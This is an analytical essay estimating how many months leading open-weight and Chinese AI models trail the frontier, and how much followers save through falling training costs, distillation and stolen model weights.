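UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to ten months for most of 2025, but by only four to seven months in mid-2026. The four-month estimate comes from short tasks and the seven-month estimate from long simulated attacks. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, although they are closer to what an attacker would do.

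Other estimates are mixed on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. In 2026, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. These estimates don't establish a trend, because the lag varies so much between tests.

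### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, but readers often take the results to show China's lag behind the United States. The two lags were nearly the same in 2026, when the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones American, but they differed in 2024, when Meta had the best open model. A fall in the open models' lag from 2023 to 2024 is therefore weak evidence about China's lag. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open models made the lag notably longer before July 2024 but barely changed it after that.

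An open model can also trail for reasons other than its developer's ability. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on the ECI. OpenAI could have released a stronger open model, so this gap reflects a business decision.

American laboratories outside the top group seem to trail the leaders by less than Chinese laboratories do. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.11 in April 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and scored 3.5 points less. xAI's Grok 4 tied with o3 in July 2025, less than three months after o3's release. The shorter lag could reflect better access to chips or to people from the leading laboratories, or more parallel work. A race model that applies the Chinese lag to every follower would overstate the leader's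 advantage over its American rivals.

### What the leaders have not released

All these lags are between public models. Leaders finish training a model some time before they release it, and they never release some models. Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one a leader released six months earlier. If the leader held its model for 3.7 months after training and the follower held its own for one month, the follower finished training 6 + 3.7 − 1 = 8.7 months after the leader.

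A gap of 3.7 months between the end of training and release is realistic. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos about 114 days before it released the related model Fable. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days, or just over seven months, before releasing it. If those two cases are typical, followers' lag behind the leaders' internal models has shrunk by more since 2023 than their lag behind the leaders' public models.

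Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, followers could catch up with every public model while falling further behind the models the leaders use internally. The lag behind public models matters for customers, who can buy only those, while the lag behind internal models matters for the pace of research, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to speed up its own work.

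### Looking back and looking ahead

A calendar lag is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to reach the leaders' present level can be much longer and, like catch-up time, depends on the follower's own speed. If a leader that gains two points a month is eight points ahead, the lag is four months, but a follower that gains one point a month needs eight months to reach the leader's present level.

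When the leader suddenly jumps ahead, the score gap widens that day but the calendar lag stays the same, because the date when the leader was at the follower's level hasn't changed. This may be why the score gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew so sharply in late 2026 while estimates in months rose much less. UK AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months cannot be used to predict when open models will match the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For the same reason, scaling01's projected lag for Mythos Preview is more than twice its figure for Kimi K3.

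Averaging the lags of past matches underestimates how far followers trail, because followers match the easy advances first and the average leaves out those they have not yet matched. Suppose the leaders make ten advances in January, and followers match five of them after four months and the other five after 12. An analyst who looks in June will see only the first five matches and calculate an average lag of four months, but the average for all ten is eight.

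The table lists the main estimates. A lag of six to nine months behind the best public American models seems better supported for the best Chinese models in late 2026 than a lag of three or four, because the shortest estimates rely on public tests or count statistical ties as matches.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | Benchmark scores | About 12 or more |
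| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese and American | Analysts' judgment | 3–6 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | ECI, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI scores | Meta and leading American laboratories | ECI, one model | 2 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and American | Nine benchmarks, some not public | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | ECI, ties count as matches | 4 |
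| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | ECI, ties do not count | 6 |
| About May 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed | Public tests | 4–6 |
| About May 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed | Private tests | 8–10 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and American | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
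| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Open and first closed agent models | Agent tests | 4.8–6 |
| 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open and American | Mozilla report | 4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese and competitors | News analysis | Up to 9 |

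## Separating imitation from falling costs

A developer that trains a model six months after the leader pays less even if it copies nothing, because chips and training methods have improved for everyone. The best Chinese models trail by roughly six to nine months, so part of their apparent savings from imitation must come from this general fall in costs.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls r-fold a year. A developer that does the work L months after the leader, and uses nothing the leader learned, pays r^(−L/12) of the leader's cost. Dividing the observed cost ratio, q, by that share removes the general fall:

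corrected ratio = q × r^(L/12)

The corrected ratio divides the follower's cost by what an independent developer would have paid at the same date. In the hypothetical example, the follower paid 65 units and a developer starting from scratch at that date would have paid 80, so the corrected ratio is 65/80, or 0.81.

A follower might spend 30 percent as much as the leader, six months later. If costs fall threefold a year, an independent developer would have spent 58 percent as much as the leader at that point, so the corrected ratio is 0.3 × 3^0.5, or 0.52. Falling costs then leave much of the follower's saving unexplained. If costs fall tenfold a year, the corrected ratio is 0.95, and falling costs explain almost all of the saving. At about 11-fold, they explain all of it, and there is no imitation advantage.

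L is the time between the two developers' spending, which may differ from the time between their releases. If the leader held back its finished model for longer than the follower did, so that their spending was 8.7 months apart, the corrected ratio at a threefold fall in costs rises from 0.52 to 0.67.

### How fast training costs fall

The usual historical estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, or 22,000-fold in all. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from specific innovations and could account for 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.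 They also cite a critique by Parker Whitfill that might cut the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of ten, which would only lower the yearly rate from 2.8 to a little over 2.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster fall using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k measures how much capability extra computation buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and then measured how fast b rose among the best models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed falls by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year. The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives about fourfold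 and the Llama 3.1 family about twentyfold.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the computation in a distilled model's final training run does not include the computation used to train its teacher. Leaving them out suits the correction, because r should describe a developer that is not learning from the leader's model. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data.

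A third estimate separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found that shared progress cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5. This is roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of their first and last periods are about 19 or 20 months apart. Nearly all of the gain came by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024. The computation a follower needed may therefore have fallen around tenfold a year if it started in early 2023, but hardly at all if it started a year later.

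The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the highest figures. For each capability level, it tracks the size of the smallest training run that had reached that level by each date. The median fall in size is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The results range widely, from twofold at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another, and the post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. A reader objected that two unusually inefficient models were largely responsible for the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

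The post deliberately includes distilled models because real followers do learn from existing ones. Its estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of how quickly a capability spreads, but a poor choice for r. With that r, the correction would subtract the savings from distillation as if they were part of the general fall in costs, even though they are part of what the correction is meant to isolate.

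Cheaper hardware lowers costs further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power an AI chip provides per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. So r is the algorithmic rate multiplied by 1.4 if q compares dollars, but only the algorithmic rate if q compares numbers of operations. Image recognition data can be used to check the multiplication. Better algorithms there halved the computation needed every nine months, or cut it 2.5-fold a year, and the combined rate with cheaper hardware is about 3.6-fold a year. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold a year.

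The table applies each estimate to the follower with a ratio of 0.3 and a delay of six months.

| Source | What the rate covers | Yearly fall from algorithms and data | Corrected ratio if q compares operations | Corrected ratio if q compares dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, identified innovations | 2.1-fold | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.50 | 0.60 |
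| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models, known distillation excluded | 6-fold | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| LessWrong post | Smallest training run at each level, distillation included | 16- to 60-fold | 1.20–2.32 | 1.43–2.76 |

A rate of three to six for algorithms and data, or about 4 to 8.5 in dollars, seems best supported for this purpose. At those rates, the follower in the example would have saved between an eighth and two fifths through something other than falling costs.

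A corrected ratio above 1 means the follower spent more than an independent developer using up-to-date methods would have. OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, had an uncorrected ratio of 0.14 after 23 months. Adjusting for costs that fall 4.2-fold a year raises it to about 2.2, because Meta largely kept to OpenAI's old methods and so gave up most of the available savings.

The rate may also be changing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall in costs would become ninefold. But improvements that Anthropic keeps to itself lower only its own costs, so r for an outsider might still be three.

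### Gains that depend on scale

Each of these rates assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

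They extrapolated the pattern to training runs of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used far more. At that scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the progress they could identify, measured in logarithms. At the smallest scales, total algorithmic progress over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, but its direction is probably right.

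A modeller should therefore use a lower r for copies of small models. A twentyfold change over ten years is 1.35-fold a year, which would raise the example's ratio from 0.30 to only 0.35.

The rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, the efficiency of a series of recent models grows by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The invention of the transformer doesn't make it cheaper for a follower to copy a 2025 model, because the leader already had it. The relevant r is the rate of improvement since the leader's training run, for a model of that size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies probably measure their progress against recent methods every few months, which would largely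 avoid the problem. Those measurements would be far better inputs than any public estimate, but the companies haven't published them.

### Training costs and running costs

Epoch AI's best-known figure on falling costs comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), who found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This figure measures what customers pay to run a model, but the follower pays to train one, so the figure does not belong in the formula. Setting r to 13 would give a corrected ratio of 1.08 in the example, which would make it seem that the follower had gained nothing from imitation.

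*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the price of using the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The paper reports an average price fall of 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold over a year.

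Prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors match it. If so, imitation causes part of the early fall.

By other measures, running costs fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold when it compares only open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used sales on a large online marketplace for AI models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70 percent a year, or 3.3-fold. Nearly all of the decline came from new models entering the market, since developers rarely cut the prices of existing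 ones.

Training and running costs can move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. But the new model costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering, which shifts part of the cost from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved performance as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, which would be enough to explain the whole saving.

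### Why followers reach old levels while leaders reach new ones

Falling costs alone don't let a follower catch up with the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, which also benefits the leader.

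Suppose a leader spends 100 units on each model, a smaller company spends 10 and a university group spends 1, and the cost of a given capability falls fourfold each year. The company can afford a capability that costs 100 today after 20 months, and the university group can afford it after 40. After those first 20 months, however, the leader's 100 units buy what would have cost 1,000 at the start, so the company is still 20 months behind even though everyone can do more than before.

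In practice, budgets grow too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computation grows 12.3-fold. A follower with a fifth as much computation as the leader would then trail by 12 × ln(5)/ln(12.3), or 7.7 months. The best Chinese models trail by about that much, and the calculation includes no leakage beyond whatever is already in the general rate of algorithmic improvement.

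One exception is a task with a ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, where the leader soon has nothing left to gain and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also note that leaders can pull further ahead by raising their spending faster than others or by keeping new methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers' methods now reach others mainly through leaks, departing staff and parallel discovery.

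### When falling costs are themselves leakage

The correction assumes that the general fall in costs would have happened without the leader. But if a leader publishes a better training method, every developer's costs fall and r goes up. The correction then removes the method's effect from the follower's savings, even though the follower's use of it was leakage.

Let s be the share of the general fall, measured in logarithms, that came from the leader's knowledge. Without the leader, costs would have fallen only r^(1−s)-fold a year, and the formula becomes

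corrected ratio = q × r^((1−s)L/12)

With r at 10, the example's corrected ratio is 0.95 if none of the general fall came from the leader, 0.53 if half of it did, and the original 0.30 if all of it did. The last case is too extreme for a ratio in dollars, since the leading laboratories are not responsible for most progress in chips. Correcting only for the hardware part of the fall gives 0.36. If s is unknown, the ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.95.

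Historically, s could be large. The transformer, which Google published, accounts for 72 percent of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. But the formula uses the leader's contribution during the months between the two projects, and that contribution is probably smaller now than it was in 2017 because leaders publish so little.

Better data may contribute more to AI progress than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer training recipes with those from newer public datasets between 2019 and 2025. On the simplest reading, better data accounts for most of the progress, though the two are hard to separate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also suggests that data quality may explain most of the gains usually credited to algorithms, but warns that relaxing some common assumptions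 could change the estimates almost tenfold.

Savings from public datasets are hard to classify as imitation or falling costs. If a university group found a better way to filter web pages, a follower that uses the resulting dataset is not benefiting from the leader's work. But if the group used the leader's model to choose or write the text, part of the follower's saving is indirect leakage from the leader. OpenWebText, the earliest dataset in Patel and Han's comparison, was an imitation of the unreleased dataset on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

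### Comparing developers with and without access

A better approach would avoid r by comparing followers at the same date. Suppose that in the same month, developers that can query a leader's model reach a certain capability for 30 units, while similar developers that cannot query it need 45. Both groups can buy the same chips and read the same papers, so the general fall in costs cancels out, and the one-third saving comes from access to the leader's outputs.

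The groups may differ in other ways, so researchers would also need their costs from before the leader's model existed. If the first group's costs were already 20 percent lower than the second's, its ratio of 0.67 should be divided by 0.80. That gives 0.83, which means access reduced costs by only 17 percent. Changes in access could provide such a comparison. For example, the LessWrong post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, though a single company would be far too small a sample.

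Sample size is a serious obstacle. Mertens and colleagues describe the log-odds of a model's score as

0.79 × log₁₀(training computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures shared progress, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder covers everything particular to one model, and it varied widely. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A follower that needs only 30 percent of the leader's computation is well within this ordinary variation, so one model that needed little computation is very weak evidence of leakage.

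With more data, the same equation could be used to measure leakage directly. If a leader's methods spread, its developer effect should shrink while the period effect grows. Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to test this. Their developer effects also mix private know-how with the use of teacher models. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient, but a company could get a large developer effect by distilling another company's model well.

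Ho and colleagues made a rough version of the access comparison by repeating their analysis with distilled models included. According to the LessWrong post, the results were similar. This might be because distillation saves little, or because many of the supposedly undistilled models had also learned from a leader's outputs. A comparison based on access would have the same problem, because a developer barred from a leader's model can still train on answers that other people have posted online or start from an open-weight model that learned from the leader. The measured difference would therefore be smaller than the true saving.

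## What followers take from leaders: distillation, theft and other channels

Release dates and budgets show how far a follower trails and roughly what it spent, but not where its progress came from. To find that out, one can list what the follower takes from the leader and examine each item. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own chips, staff and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, the use of American models in research, and purchased training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks used in reinforcement learning.

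What followers get from the US includes more than leakage. A smuggled chip provides no knowledge of how to train a model, and paying full price for a training environment is an ordinary purchase. These inputs would also be affected in different ways if the leader stopped advancing.

| What the follower uses | Is it leakage? | If the leader stops advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chips, staff and data | No | Continues |
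| Smuggled chips | No, they are hardware | Continues |
| Purchased training environments | Not at full price | Mostly continues |
| Distillation | Yes, if the leader forbids it | Fades as the follower nears the best model it can query |
| Espionage and returning staff | Yes, where they bring secrets | Fades as the secrets run out |
| The leader's models as research tools | Only without permission or full payment | Continues, but the tools stop improving |

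A follower that uses the leader's model to write code and run experiments works faster, no matter how small the gap is. In a race model, this help would act like an increase in the follower's own research, *a*, even though it comes from the leader.

Followers' home-grown progress is also hard to isolate. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, Chinese laboratories build on DeepSeek's open base models. An outsider could mistake the resulting progress for leakage from the United States, though some of it may be indirect leakage if DeepSeek's models learned from American ones. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

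### What distillation saves

The clearest direct measurement comes from Alibaba, which distilled one of its own models and published the results in its 2025 technical report on Qwen3. The company took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and continued its training in two ways. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a larger Qwen3 model took 1,800, a ratio of 0.10. The distilled version also scored higher on a mathematics competition test, with 74 percent compared with 68 percent for the reinforcement learning version.

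This comparison covers only one stage of training, so it does not give an imitation cost ratio for a whole model. Both versions started from the same model, which had already been pre-trained and had learned from a teacher's written answers. The 1,800 hours also exclude the resources used to create the larger model, which distillation requires.

How much a follower saves by cutting the cost of reinforcement learning depends on that stage's share of the total bill. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to turn V3 into R1, about 5 percent of the $5.9 million total for both. Cutting that stage to a tenth of its cost would have saved about $265,000 and left 95 percent of the bill. If reinforcement learning made up half of the total, as it might for some newer models, the same tenfold cut would reduce the bill to 55 percent of the original.

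Alibaba's method also needs the probability the teacher would give to every possible next token as the smaller model attempts each task. A developer can get these probabilities from its own model or an open-weight one, but a follower that queries a closed model usually gets little more than the text. The 0.10 figure is therefore probably too low for a Chinese laboratory that distils Claude or GPT.

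Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI also notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini model does much worse on some tests.

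The results of distilling DeepSeek's R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 show how far the answer depends on the test.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 80 percent | 97 percent | 72 percent |
| Student | 32 billion | 73 percent | 94 percent | 62 percent |
| Student | 7 billion | 56 percent | 93 percent | 49 percent |
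| Student | 1.5 billion | 29 percent | 84 percent | 34 percent |

On MATH, the student with 7 billion parameters scored nearly as well as R1. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark where guessing among four choices scores 25 percent, the student scored 24 points above guessing and R1 scored 47 points above. An estimate of how much distillation transfers would therefore depend on the benchmark, from about half using only GPQA Diamond to almost everything using only MATH.

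Even a threefold saving in computation could shorten a follower's lag by several months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. If effective computation grows 12.3-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a follower with a ninth of the leader's computation trails by 12 × ln(9)/ln(12.3), or 10.5 months. If distillation makes the follower's computation go three times as far, the lag falls to 12 × ln(3)/ln(12.3), or 5.3 months.

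Solving the same formula for efficiency shows that a follower six to nine months behind would need to use its computation only 1.4 to 2.6 times as efficiently as the leader, including gains from both leakage and its own ingenuity. This is a rough guide at best, because the nine-to-one ratio compares two countries and the lag compares individual models. Still, it suggests that distillation doesn't have to be extraordinarily powerful to explain China's position.

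### How much followers have collected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. The company reported in February that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The laboratories mainly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning.

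DeepSeek, whose R1 model did most to start the debate about Chinese imitation, thus accounts for about 1 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would have produced about 1.2 billion tokens. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion, so MiniMax had enough material for a large effect on its models, but DeepSeek probably did not, at least from Claude. DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

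Buying 100 billion tokens of text is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million output tokens, so that much text would cost $2.5 million.

Anthropic also observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The information lag was a day at most, though training on the answers would have taken much longer.

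Outsiders cannot check these figures, which depend on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and puts the scale at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

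That can't mean the core of the training data by volume, since even MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. Distilled answers are most useful in later training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly change a model's behavior. The agencies also believe that distillation saves time and money, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*.

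*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters review, published in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the largest of five causes can still account for less than half of the progress.

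The documents contain more evidence about cheap models than about frontier models. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another project, published in February 2026, researchers trained a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. A company trying to catch up with the best American models would be unlikely to choose such an old teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

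Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the boldest claim about the value of leakage. It argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting around chip controls and by misusing American models, both for distillation and as research tools. It suggests that stopping all of this might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate combines distillation with access to chips, so even if it is right, it does not give a value for distillation alone. The two are also complements, since Anthropic notes that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, describes the effectiveness and cost of distillation as still unresolved, which seems the fairest summary of the public evidence.

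### Long tasks

Distillation may transfer much less capability on tasks that take many steps. In April 2026 the newsletter Gradient Flow judged that the American lead in coding agents was large and did not appear to be shrinking. It argued that a laboratory limits how capable its models can become if it relies too heavily on a stronger model's outputs instead of investing in its own data.

A student model can look like a good copy of its teacher on short tasks but do much worse on long ones, partly because small differences in error rates compound. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the student 98 percent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The teacher then completes 90 percent of 10-step tasks and the student 82 percent. On 100-step tasks, their success rates fall to 37 and 13 percent.

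A student also gets into situations that its teacher would have avoided. The teacher's answers contain few examples of how to recover from them, so the student has to learn this from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning. This would help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by more than seven months on a long simulated network attack but by five months on short cyber tasks. A shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, though, because reinforcement learning on long tasks needs a lot of computation.

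Followers mostly asked Claude about long tasks, so they evidently think a teacher model can help with them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, making Claude the scorer for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Followers can also have the leader's model write the practice tasks. The leader's model can therefore make reinforcement learning cheaper even where training on its answers is no substitute.

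### Identifying the teacher

Researchers would not have to rely on the leader's accusations if they could tell from a model's answers which teacher it had learned from. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called SCOUT, in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the old car stopped" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb, and then counts sequences of three to five parts of speech. It builds an average profile for each possible teacher, discards the patterns that all of them use about equally often, and measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

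Raw distances can mislead, because some models write in such an ordinary way that everyone's text resembles theirs. SCOUT therefore scores each candidate by

(student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

Suppose the student's distance is 0.28 from teacher A and 0.30 from teacher B. The other candidates average 0.30 from A and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.05 for each. The scores are then −0.4 for A and −2.0 for B. SCOUT picks B because the student is unusually close to B, even though it is slightly closer to A. If the two best scores are nearly equal, SCOUT does not identify a teacher.

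Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had built by further training R1's distilled students. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. On two sets of conversational prompts, the other methods identified between zero and four of the 12. On mathematics prompts, several did about as well as SCOUT.

These conditions were favourable because the students descended from models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and R1 was on the list of candidates. A model may have been distilled even if SCOUT identifies no teacher. Closely related teachers can also be too similar to tell apart, so a match with one model might reflect another that had learned from it.

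For a race model, the main limitation is that writing style doesn't measure how much capability a follower gained from a leader. A follower might pick up a leader's stylistic habits from a modest number of answers and learn little else, or it might rewrite the answers in another style before training on them and learn a great deal. SCOUT could help establish which followers distilled from which leaders, but estimating how many months they gained would require a separate measurement.

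### Stolen parameters

Distillation brings a follower closer to the leader gradually, while stealing a model's parameters does so all at once. As with a generic drug, the cost ratio for the stolen model could be below 0.01, but the follower still has to pay for its next model. Suppose each generation costs the leader 100 units and a follower normally pays 65, but it steals one model for 1 unit. Over four generations, the follower pays 1 + 3 × 65 = 196 units and the leader pays 400. The follower's average cost ratio is 0.49, so the theft saves it much less than the stolen model's ratio of 0.01 suggests.

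The capability gap reopens as well. Take the follower from the first section, which is 10 points behind, gains a point a month less than the leader before any borrowing, and has a diffusion rate of 10 percent. If it steals the leader's best model, the gap drops to zero, and for the moment there is nothing left to borrow. The leader then pulls away by a point a month at first, and more slowly as the gap grows. The gap after *t* months is

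10 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

Half of the gap returns after seven months and 70 percent after a year. A modeller should therefore treat theft as a separate event rather than a permanent increase in δ. The gap might reopen more slowly if the follower used the stolen model in its own research, or trained its own models on the stolen model's full output probabilities.

Running a stolen model also takes chips. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2,800 gigabytes, or the memory of about 20 large AI chips. A government could easily afford that for one copy, but running thousands of copies for research or for customers would be much harder. Taboga reports that even Moonshot, which owns the model, had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity.

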